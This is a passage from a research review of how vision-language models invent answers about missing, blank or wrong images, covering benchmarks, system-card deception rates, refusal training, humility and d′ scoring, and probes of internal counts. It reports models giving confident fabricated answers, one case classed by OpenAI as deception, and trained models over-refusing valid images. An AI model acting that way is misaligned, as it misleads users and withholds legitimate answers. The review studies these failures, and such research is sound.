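Gemini 3 Pro's scores are well below the reported average. They also conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Images added 36.7 points to Gemini 3 Pro's image-free accuracy of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to its 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run, but either way, the 70% to 80% figure looks better supported for some models than for others.

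The mirage score also counts lucky guesses. Random guessing on five-option questions would get 20% accuracy, which is a mirage score of 33% when divided by GPT-5.1's 61.5% accuracy with images. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers the ratio from 71% to 57%. Luck matters even more for VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark in the study, because its questions are yes/no. Random guessing would get 50% accuracy there, which is a mirage score of 62.5% when compared with a model that scored 80% with images.

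These scores also provide little evidence about honesty, and mainly show how much the questions reveal about their answers. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so it could not decline without disobeying. The prompts also named the benchmark, and in a separate check this alone made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate without images, perhaps because it had learned patterns from published questions.

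Another experiment suggests that models draw on more than an obvious best guess when they answer without an image. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. It scored lower on all three benchmarks than when it answered as though it had the image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. The researchers infer that a model acting as though it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, benchmark designers who screen out guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

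Simpler explanations are possible. The instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, and either request might have changed how the model approached the question. The experiment covers only one model, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the internal mechanism.

A text-only version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The comparison with radiologists favours the model, since they had not studied 100,000 similar questions. But the result shows that a system that has never received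 an image can score highly and give convincing explanations of X-rays.

### Laboratories' tests with missing images

OpenAI tested its own models by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the thinking version of GPT-5. In its GPT-5 launch announcement, OpenAI describes these replies as confident answers about images that did not exist.

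The improvement followed training in which OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including questions with missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not. This may partly explain why 9% is so far below the rates on Phantom-0, which also tested GPT-5. The questions also differ, and it is easier to invent a bird than an exact value from an unseen chart.

The gain did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 four months later, divides the test by how strictly the prompt controls the format of the answer:

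| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that some prompts demanded a strict format, such as only an integer, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining. This accounts for only part of the increase, because the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient formats. Strict formats also don't force a model to invent an answer, since GPT-5.1 did no worse under them. The rise from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% is less certain, because the first test counted replies classified as deceptive, while OpenAI describes the later one as measuring whether the model attempts an answer.

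OpenAI classifies these results as deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's own reasoning or actions. That is a fair description if the model's reasoning mentions that the chart is missing but its reply still gives a value from it. If the reasoning does not mention that the chart is missing, the reply is a claim without evidence, and MASK would not count it as a lie. The published rates do not separate these two cases. Over the same period, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so an overall honesty figure can improve while this problem gets worse.

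Anthropic's tests cover missing inputs in general, not images specifically. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model invented nothing in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to invent inputs.

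### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the fact that training also rewards answers that a model predicts from the words alone, and they work out how little a model can lose by ignoring the image. For an image V, a question Q and an answer A, the best model that ignores the image and the best one that uses it differ in average training loss by:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

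Here H measures uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty given both the question and the image.

Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 5% are green, and that the picture always shows the color clearly. Ignoring the picture then raises a model's average loss by about 0.29 bits per answer. If the pictures show red and blue cups equally often, ignoring the picture raises the loss by a full bit. Training therefore pushes a model much less strongly to use the picture for a banana's color than for a cup's.

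This proof about ideal models shows that a low training loss doesn't guarantee that a model uses its images, though it doesn't show that any real model ignores them.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the training loss does not determine how a model responds to them. They suppose that the model answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. Medical images are often collected because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro invented so many diseases. This explanation is a hypothesis, though the results of their own training experiments fit it well.

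### Training models to decline

Their remedy, support completion, adds the missing cases to the training data. Each question appears four times: with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from a different field. The model learns to answer the first and decline the other three. An earlier training stage adjusts the connector so that each question matches its own image better than four other images. The training set has 12,000 examples, built from 3,000 questions in ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames.

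Ahmed and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 new questions. Their main judge uses a caption of the image the model received, so it distinguishes an honest description of the wrong picture from a mirage. Ten base models had mirage rates between 45.0% and 88.2% before training. Across 15 training runs, the rates fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The judge tends to flag too many replies, so the true rates are probably lower before and after training.

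The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the improvement came from:

| Image supplied | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Mistaken refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. These are also the hardest for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images. Wrong images of the right kind matter in practice because a misfiled scan is likely to be of the same kind as the correct one.

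The drawback is that models also refuse some valid images, and the runs with the lowest mirage rates tend to refuse the most. The lowest rate, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that few users would want, because it refused 44.3% of the valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The balance between mirages and mistaken refusals can be adjusted after training, however. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which reduced one Qwen model's mistaken refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

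They also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples, this time without the connector stage:

| Training examples | Mirage rate | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

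Further training on ordinary questions with correct images more than doubled the mirage rate, which supports the idea that models learn to answer even when the image is missing. Some of the increase may come from answer style. A model trained to reply with a single word has little room to mention a problem, and telling the original model to answer directly also raised its rate, to 89.9%. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with strict formats.

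Training models to refuse did not solve the problem either, because what they learned generalized poorly. Models that learned to reject unanswerable questions about correct images still produced many mirages when the image was wrong. Training with blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the models still produced them at a rate of 91.6% on both kinds of wrong image.

The result for blank images bears on the feasibility clause in Evans and colleagues' negligence standard. Retraining changed only small additions to the language model and left the encoder and connector the same, yet mirages on blank images fell from 72.4% to zero. The language model must therefore have already been receiving enough information to detect a blank image. That makes the original failure look more like carelessness than blindness, although a model can receive information without having learned to use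 it. Other researchers have trained probes to predict mirages from a model's activations, which may help settle how much the original models register.

### From missing images to ordinary errors

A model that guesses well without images may still use them when it has them, and comparing its scores with and without images doesn't show whether it does. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without images and 90 right with them, its mirage score is 78% (70/90) whether it guessed the same 70 both times and used the images only for the other 20, or examined all 100 images and read 90 of them correctly.

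Some results from Asadi and colleagues show that models use their images a good deal. To make benchmarks harder to guess, they removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without an image. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8%. Models that didn't use the images would still have got most of these questions wrong.

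The results on MicroVQA were very different. On its 240 remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.2%, while random guessing among five options would give 20%. The models may be ignoring the microscope images or interpreting them badly. The filter also tends to keep questions for which prior knowledge suggests a wrong answer, and those are harder than average. A model's use of images in one field is therefore poor evidence of how it uses them in another.

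Removing guessable questions eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, but some of that loss could be due to luck. If three models each chose at random among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so a benchmark that truly required images could lose nearly half its questions this way. The models' guesses are probably more alike than random ones, which would make the loss from luck somewhat smaller.

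None of these studies measures attribute, relation and counting claims separately. The replies to Phantom-0 contain all three, for example the reddish hue of Mars, a stroke on the left side of the brain and the crowd of 98 people. But the judge gives one verdict on each reply, so the rates don't show whether models invent colours more readily than positions or numbers. The support-completion results have the same limitation.

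In one direct test, training a model to decline did not measurably improve the accuracy of its answers about real images. Ahmed and colleagues retrained a model with a method that nearly eliminated mirages on blank images, then tested it on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to check whether answers depend on the image. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

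A result with blurred images is more encouraging. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images, one retrained Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0%, so its refusals depend at least partly on how clear the image is. This is close to the case of the kitchen cups in deep shadow, but the training teaches a model to refuse the whole question. An honest description of the kitchen would name the dog and the table and express doubt only about the colour of the cups.

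## Tests of whether models decline unsupported answers

If a user asks about the colour of a cup in deep shadow, the model should be able to decline that question and still answer others about the image. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this ability, because a model can be good at picking "red" from a list of colours but bad at noticing that none of the listed colours fits, or that the shadow hides the colour. A test of this ability needs to mix questions the model should decline with questions it should answer.

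### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can then only gain by guessing, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns none. Of the ten popular language-model benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

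They propose putting a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants. Guessing then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With t at 75%, a model loses 3 points for a mistake. If it guessed at random among four colours for the shadowed cup, it would average 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points, so it should decline.

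*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tested this on 4,326 factual questions without images. Each of four leading models answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61% correct, so a developer watching only accuracy would reject the method. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models, whether or not the rule penalized mistakes.

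The argument about scoring applies equally to questions about images, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from these incentives. Models developed under similar incentives behave very differently. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-90B refused 55.3% of the unanswerable questions in MoHoBench and QVQ-72B only 7.4%, so other choices in training must matter a great deal too.

### How HumbleBench measures rejection

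The largest test of this kind for objects, attributes and relations is HumbleBench, by Tong and colleagues. They took 4,500 photographs with detailed labels for objects and relations, and had an older vision-language model describe each object to supply possible attributes. GPT-4-Turbo used the labels and descriptions to write 41,843 draft questions. Four team members checked each question against its photograph and kept 22,831. Each question has five options, and the last, "None of the above", is correct for 14.57% of the questions.

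A model that never chose "none" but answered everything else correctly would score 85.43%, higher than any of the 27 models tested. Tong and colleagues therefore report rejection separately:

| Model | Correct when a listed answer is right | Chooses "none" when it is right | Chooses "none" when it is wrong | Humility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.99% | 34.59% | 1.57% | 66.51% |
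| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.59% | 51.78% | 4.65% | 73.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.81% | 52.38% | 4.89% | 73.75% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.63% | 47.38% | 5.97% | 70.70% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 78.63% | 43.47% | 4.20% | 69.63% |
| GPT-5 | 78.42% | 38.41% | 3.12% | 67.64% |
| Cambrian | 53.90% | 65.32% | 28.64% | 68.34% |

The humility score averages two success rates, choosing "none" when it is right and avoiding it when it is wrong. For Qwen3-VL-235B:

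humility score = ½ × [34.59% + (100% − 1.57%)] = 66.51%

A model would score 50% if it always chose "none" or if it never did. Qwen3-VL-235B has the best recognition of all 27 models, but it rejects the false options only about a third of the time when it should. The two Gemini models do so about half the time. Cambrian, a small open model, rejects them more often than either Gemini model, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the questions that have a correct option.

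Larger models are not reliably better at correctly choosing "none". Qwen3-VL-235B did so only about two percentage points more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, from the same family. The position of the "none" option isn't the main problem either. When Tong and colleagues shuffled the options for 20 open models, the average rate of correct rejections fell only from 25.74% to 24.21%.

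"None of the above" is a definite claim, however, and differs from admitting doubt. A model that sees yellow cups can reject "red, blue, green or white" with complete confidence. Tong and colleagues also removed questions that people couldn't settle from the image, so their test would not include the shadowed cup. Some failures are probably misperceptions. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL reports one sandwich on a table that holds a loaf of bread. If the model mistook the loaf for a sandwich, it had no reason to reject that option.

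Misperception can't explain most of the failures, though. In another version of the test, Tong and colleagues deleted the correct option from every question, so "none" was always the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL had picked the correct option in 79% of the questions that offered one, but it chose "none" for only 29% of the questions in this version. For about half of the questions, it must have picked the right answer when it was available and a wrong one when it wasn't.

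This still doesn't prove that the model had information showing the second answer was false. Picking the best of four colours takes less evidence than deciding that none is good enough. A model that represents the cup only as vaguely reddish could choose "red" from one list and "orange" from another. It would then be making a claim without enough evidence, not contradicting evidence it had.

### Caution without better judgment

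One obvious remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Tong and colleagues added an instruction to choose "none" unless the image clearly supported another option. These are the averages for the 20 open models:

| | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "none", all questions | 8.21% | 14.97% |
| Chooses "none" when it is right | 25.74% | 37.43% |
| Chooses "none" when it is wrong | 5.23% | 11.15% |
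| Correct when a listed answer is right | 71.29% | 64.57% |
| Humility score | 60.25% | 63.14% |
| d′ | 1.15 | 1.02 |

The humility score went up, but so did mistaken rejections. To find out whether the models had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, Tong and colleagues used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a model has some degree of doubt about the listed options and chooses "none" when the doubt passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more rejections of both kinds. By contrast, d′ measures how far apart the model's doubts are for the two kinds of question, whatever the threshold:

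d′ = z(rate of correct rejections) − z(rate of mistaken rejections)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-VL rejected 32.33% of the questions it should have rejected (z = −0.46) and 3.20% of those it should not have (z = −1.85). The difference between the two z values, called d′, was 1.39. With the cautious prompt, the rates were 44.88% and 8.02%, and d′ was 1.27. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart would have a d′ of zero.

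Ranking models by d′ instead of humility score can reverse their order. LLaVA-CoT, a version of LLaMA-3.2 trained to reason in steps, has a higher humility score than LLaMA-3.2 (61.23% compared with 54.80%) but a lower d′ (1.10 compared with 1.24). It chooses "none" more readily but is no better at distinguishing when that answer is correct.

The prompt brought no general improvement in d′, and only two of the 20 models gained more than 0.1. The average fell from 1.15 to 1.02, but this isn't strong evidence that caution makes judgment worse. Two models, Molmo and DeepSeek-VL2, account for much of the drop, and d′ can shift with the threshold if the model's uncertainty doesn't follow the bell curves that the formula assumes.

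Prompts can help more when a model rarely declines by default. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered the images or wording of exam and document questions so that about half had no reliable answer. On the exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.2% of the unanswerable ones with an ordinary prompt, but 41.7% with a prompt that spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer. The published rates imply that, with the second prompt, it declined only about 5% of the answerable questions. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell only slightly, from 60.7% to 59.7%.

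The ordinary prompt in that study allowed models to decline but didn't mention that they could, whereas HumbleBench lists "none" as an answer to every question. This may explain why the two results differ. Claude's answers to the ordinary prompt also look negligent by the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, because the model could feasibly have recognised many of these questions as unanswerable.

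Adding a second model call to check the first produced a much worse trade-off. When a checker could override its answers, Claude declined 82.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38.2%. No system in the study scored above 65% on both kinds of question.

### Missing evidence and poor evidence

One version of HumbleBench replaces the photographs with random noise, so "none" is the only defensible answer. The 20 open models chose it 54.14% of the time on average, and 66.45% when told to rely strictly on visual evidence.

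The models varied widely. VILA1.5 chose "none" for only 12.74% of the noise questions, and its answers matched those for the missing photographs 40.57% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. The instruction to rely on visual evidence raised InternVL3's score from 37.74% to 89.16% but lowered DeepSeek-VL2's from 71.04% to 5.69%.

Qwen2.5-VL chose "none" for 90.52% of the noise images, but for only 32.33% of the ordinary photographs where "none" was the correct answer. Recognising that an image shows nothing is evidently much easier than recognising that a real scene lacks what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap. Training models on blank images did little to prevent mirages when the models were shown the wrong image instead.

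When Zhu and colleagues added noise to photographs but left the scene partly visible, the five models they tested generally refused fewer unanswerable questions. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects. Madhusudhan and colleagues likewise report that models decline when evidence is absent but try to interpret damaged or contradictory evidence. If this holds for ordinary photographs, a model is more likely to make up an answer about a cup in deep shadow than about a photograph that failed to upload.

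How often models refuse also depends on why a question is unanswerable. MoHoBench has 12,158 questions of four types. Models were best at refusing questions that needed outside information, such as why some elephants had gathered by the water, and questions with a false premise, such as one about a blizzard in a scene without one. Most models refused fewer than 5% of subjective or philosophical questions, though answering may be reasonable when a question asks for an opinion.

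### Tests that a simple rule can pass

Because MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, it can't detect a model that refuses everything. Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on examples of honest refusals, and its refusal rate rose from 28.92% to 98.86%. But the average quality of its stated reasons fell from 6.99 to 3.10 out of ten, as it was often unable to explain what was missing. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by only about one point, which suggests that it didn't start refusing everything.

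Paired questions offer better protection against models that score well by always refusing or never refusing. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced three kinds of unsolvable multiple-choice question. For the kitchen, these might be a question about the cups' colour without "red" among the options, the same question with only animals as options, and a question about the colour of a bowl that isn't there. *Dr. No* (2026) describes the benchmark's strictest score, dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines its unsolvable partner, so both strategies score zero.

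Even when questions are paired, editing the images can reveal which ones are unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) cites TUBench, which makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A probe given only the image could identify the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy. A model could pass such a test by declining whenever it detects a blank patch. The same problem may affect the exam questions that Madhusudhan and colleagues masked or blurred. *From Knowing to Abstaining* avoids it by using unedited photographs that lack the necessary evidence.

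### How people compare

Tong and colleagues had five people with university degrees each answer 100 HumbleBench questions, 50 of them ordinary and 50 "stress" questions in which a false option had replaced the correct one. On the ordinary questions, people chose "none" in 67.5% of the cases where it was right, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model. When a listed answer was right, people picked it 68.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

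People therefore seem better at rejecting false options but no better at recognition. However, each person saw only eight ordinary questions for which "none" was right, so the gap between 67.5% and 52.5% is six answers out of 40. People also made more mistaken rejections than Gemini 3 Flash (7.6% compared with 3.3%), and applying the d′ formula to these averages gives about 1.9 for both. In this small sample, the human advantage may reflect a greater willingness to choose "none" rather than better discrimination.

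The design may have made people more willing to answer "None". It was the right answer to 58 of the 100 questions each person answered, and although nobody told them so, they could have noticed. The models answered each question separately, so they could not use this pattern.

The stress questions provide more data, with 250 human answers, of which 62.0% were "none". The 20 open models averaged 24.3% on the same questions with the correct option deleted. This gap is too large to be explained by a few answers, but it isn't a fixed difference between people and models, since GLM-4.1V-Thinking reached 60.8%.

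### How many errors are faulty labels

The people in this study disagreed with each other fairly often. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.454, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful people give different answers about the same photograph, some of the answers counted as model errors may be reasonable readings of the picture.

All five people answered 25 of the ordinary questions, which allows a direct check of the benchmark's answers. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 21 and disagreed on one, and there was no majority on the other three. That makes 16% of the labels doubtful, though with so few questions the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 36%. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, got 22.7% of all the questions wrong, so doubtful labels could account for a small part of its errors or most of them.

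Relation questions are a particular concern because reviewers deleted 50.21% of the drafts, compared with 40.86% for objects. These figures indicate how often GPT-4-Turbo wrote bad questions, but not how many the reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 90% of the faulty drafts and deleted no good ones, about 11% of the surviving relation questions and 8% of the surviving object questions would be faulty. A gap of a few points between relations and objects could therefore come from the labels alone.

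Wrong "none" labels would affect the rejection results most directly, since they would penalise a model for picking a correct option. The reviewers found and corrected roughly 1,400 such labels. If they missed one in ten of the wrong labels, about 5% of the final "none" questions would have the wrong answer. That would lower the rejection rates slightly, but it couldn't explain why the best models miss about half of these questions.

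In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled POPE's questions about objects. Two people re-examined all 500 images. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Nobody seems to have relabelled a large benchmark of attributes or relations.

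Correcting these faults changed the rankings. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 score of the 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones. The average number of objects that Ovis2-4B appeared to miss fell from 206 to 56. But on the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models.

Label errors especially distort the measured error rate of confident answers. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers after a single look at the image if a reliability score is high enough. On POPE, 234 of these quick answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors. Labels for spatial relations, such as whether one cup is "behind" or "beside" another, are probably at least as unreliable as labels for whether an object is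 present.

### Whether stated confidence reflects the image

A model that is unsure of a cup's color could say that the cup is probably red and give a probability, rather than answer outright or decline. Its confidence is calibrated if the probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Asking models to rate their confidence can make them decline more unanswerable questions. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it declined 39.0% of the unanswerable exam questions, compared with 4.9% without this request. However, its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 62.8%.

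Good calibration does not guarantee grounding. If 95% of the bananas in a test are yellow, a model that ignores the image and always answers "yellow, 95% sure" is perfectly calibrated, even though it is just as sure about the green ones. A test of grounding also has to check whether the model's confidence changes with the visual evidence.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written. It replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer with something quite different, and the stated confidence often changed very little. Training to improve calibration made this more common. A model's confidence can therefore become more accurate on average while depending less on what the model has written about the image.

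Two training methods aim to base a model's stated confidence on the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains the model to report its confidence in its perception and its reasoning separately, so that fluent reasoning can't hide poor perception. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) covers questions about objects. It alters important parts of images to different degrees and trains the model to report lower confidence when the alteration is greater.

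Almost no published work appears to compare calibration across objects, attributes, relations and counts. The multiple-choice results from CDH-Bench give a reason to expect differences, because models' wrong answers gave the usual value more often for attributes than for counts. If models are also more confident in familiar answers, their confidence should be least reliable for attributes such as colour, but nobody seems to have tested this.

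## Measurements inside the model

When a model is shown a five-legged dog and answers that it has four legs, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model missed the fifth leg or detected it and answered "four" anyway. With an open model, researchers can look for evidence of the fifth leg in the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. A language model computes these in a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 64 in Qwen3-VL-32B), and each layer builds on the output of the one before. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-5, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

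### Presence, use and belief

A researcher could train a probe for the colour of cups by showing a model thousands of pictures of kitchens with red or blue cups, recording the activations, and fitting a simple classifier that predicts the colour from them. If the classifier does well on new pictures, the activations contain the colour in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it. The raw pixels also contain the colour, and a classifier could find it there without any vision-language model. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier probing studies of counting. They point out that with pictures as simple as black dots on a white background, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input.

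Attention maps show which parts of the input a model draws on as it produces a word. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. A head that puts most of its weight on a dog's legs draws information from that part of the picture, but the weight doesn't show what that information is.

Researchers have to change information inside the model to test whether it affects the answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two pictures, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes to match the first picture. In steering, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations to push the model towards a particular answer. If the answer changes, those activations can influence it, although strong steering may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

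Belief is a stricter standard than presence or use. MASK credits a model with a belief only if the model answers neutral questions consistently. If a probe can recover "red" but the model never reports red, however the question is worded, then by MASK's standard the model doesn't believe the cups are red. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that the information reached the model, but weak evidence that the model said something it believed to be false.

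### Whether the right count is inside

Most of this research is about counting. Vo and colleagues had found leg counts in the features of image encoders. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced count information into the language model. They showed Qwen3-VL-32B small Go boards with up to 20 black stones, mixed with white stones as distractors. The model's accuracy fell sharply beyond five black stones and was close to zero by 15.

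Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether each position on the board held a black stone, then added up the detections. On average, this total was within 0.1 of the true number, even for boards that the model usually miscounted. The probe was 99.4% accurate at the end of the image encoder and stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model.

However, the researchers did the adding themselves. The probe shows that the model had a record of where the stones were, but not that it ever worked out the total. A model in this position has perceived the stones correctly and then given a number it hasn't properly derived. That is closer to claiming something without enough evidence than to contradicting evidence it holds.

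A tiny model that Pang and colleagues trained from scratch came closer to having a total that it couldn't output. It learned to count characters in text up to 99, but stones in pictures only up to 49. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number, and its wrong answers were often 49 or a small number such as 5. But when judging whether a board and a line of text had the same number of items, it was right more than 70% of the time over much of that range, against 50% for guessing. It must therefore have encoded some information about the quantity.

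On boards with fewer than 50 stones, the researchers also hid the activations for between one and five of the stones, and the model's answer fell by exactly the number hidden. This shows that the model was using the same information the probe detects. But this model's training was designed to leave a gap between large quantities in pictures and the words for them, and Qwen3-VL may fail for other reasons.

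In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for the total count in the activations of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They showed the models pictures of one to nine objects and probed the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One probe predicted the true number of objects and another predicted the number the model would give. The probes for the true number had F1 scores above 80%, except for the simplest design.

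The weakest model, InternVL2-1B, counted correctly in only 24% to 30% of the synthetic pictures. If its probe was right about 80% of the time, then in at least half of the pictures the probe found the correct number while the model gave a wrong answer. This is the best evidence so far that a model can represent the right count internally but output a different one.

The last token has no direct access to the image, so the model must have carried some information there, but that information need not be a count. The objects were all the same size and stood on a white background, so a probe might do well just by reading how much of the picture they covered.

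The two probes also relied on different patterns in the activations. El-Shangiti and colleagues measured their overlap on a scale from 0 (completely separate directions) to 1 (the same directions). The more flexible probes scored close to 0, and the linear ones scored higher but still low. They conclude that the true count is present but only weakly connected to the answer. The conclusion is plausible, but activations have so many dimensions that they can carry one fact in several places, so two probes trained on the same fact might also have little overlap.

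To test for a causal link, the researchers steered InternVL2-1B towards the correct count. For example, when the model answered "five" for a picture of seven objects, they took the probe's pattern for seven, subtracted its pattern for five, and added the result to the model's activations. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Random patterns of the same size didn't help, and large ones made the model worse.

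The experiment shows that these activations influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, and a push towards "nine" would presumably have produced more answers of "nine" even when that was wrong. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model itself had the right answer.

### Whether the model could have known it was wrong

The negligence standard proposed by Evans and colleagues depends on whether a system could feasibly have recognised that its statement was probably false. A third probe from El-Shangiti and colleagues is relevant because it predicts from the activations whether the model's count will be wrong. The probe's F1 score was above 90% for InternVL2-1B.

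That figure is less impressive than it looks because the model was wrong about 74% of the time on the synthetic pictures. A detector that always predicted an error would therefore have an F1 score of about 85% for the error class. The probe could also succeed by detecting that a picture contains many objects, since models make more mistakes on larger numbers. That would still be a useful signal for when the model should hedge, but it isn't the same as detecting a particular mistake.

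Che and colleagues found another possible sign of doubt in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They translated the output of individual attention heads into the words it made most likely. For a picture with one dot, the words from one late head included "no" and "unnecessary". For pictures with many dots, they included Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" alongside the digits. The prompt had asked for only a number, which left the model no room to express difficulty. One head in one model is thin evidence, but it suggests that the model has some information about difficulty that is lost before it answers.

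### How a count reaches the answer

In the same study, Che and colleagues traced how a count moves through the model, using 100 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, for example three and five. They copied activations from the five-dot run into the three-dot run and checked whether the answer became "five". Copying the image tokens' activations had this effect up to about layer 15. After that, the image tokens quickly lost influence, while the influence of the prompt's last token grew, peaking at layer 23. The correct number began to appear among the model's ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26 and became the most likely word in the last two layers.

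This is strong evidence that the model uses the image to count small numbers of dots. But it mainly explains how counting works when it succeeds, because the test depends on the model giving the correct number for each picture.

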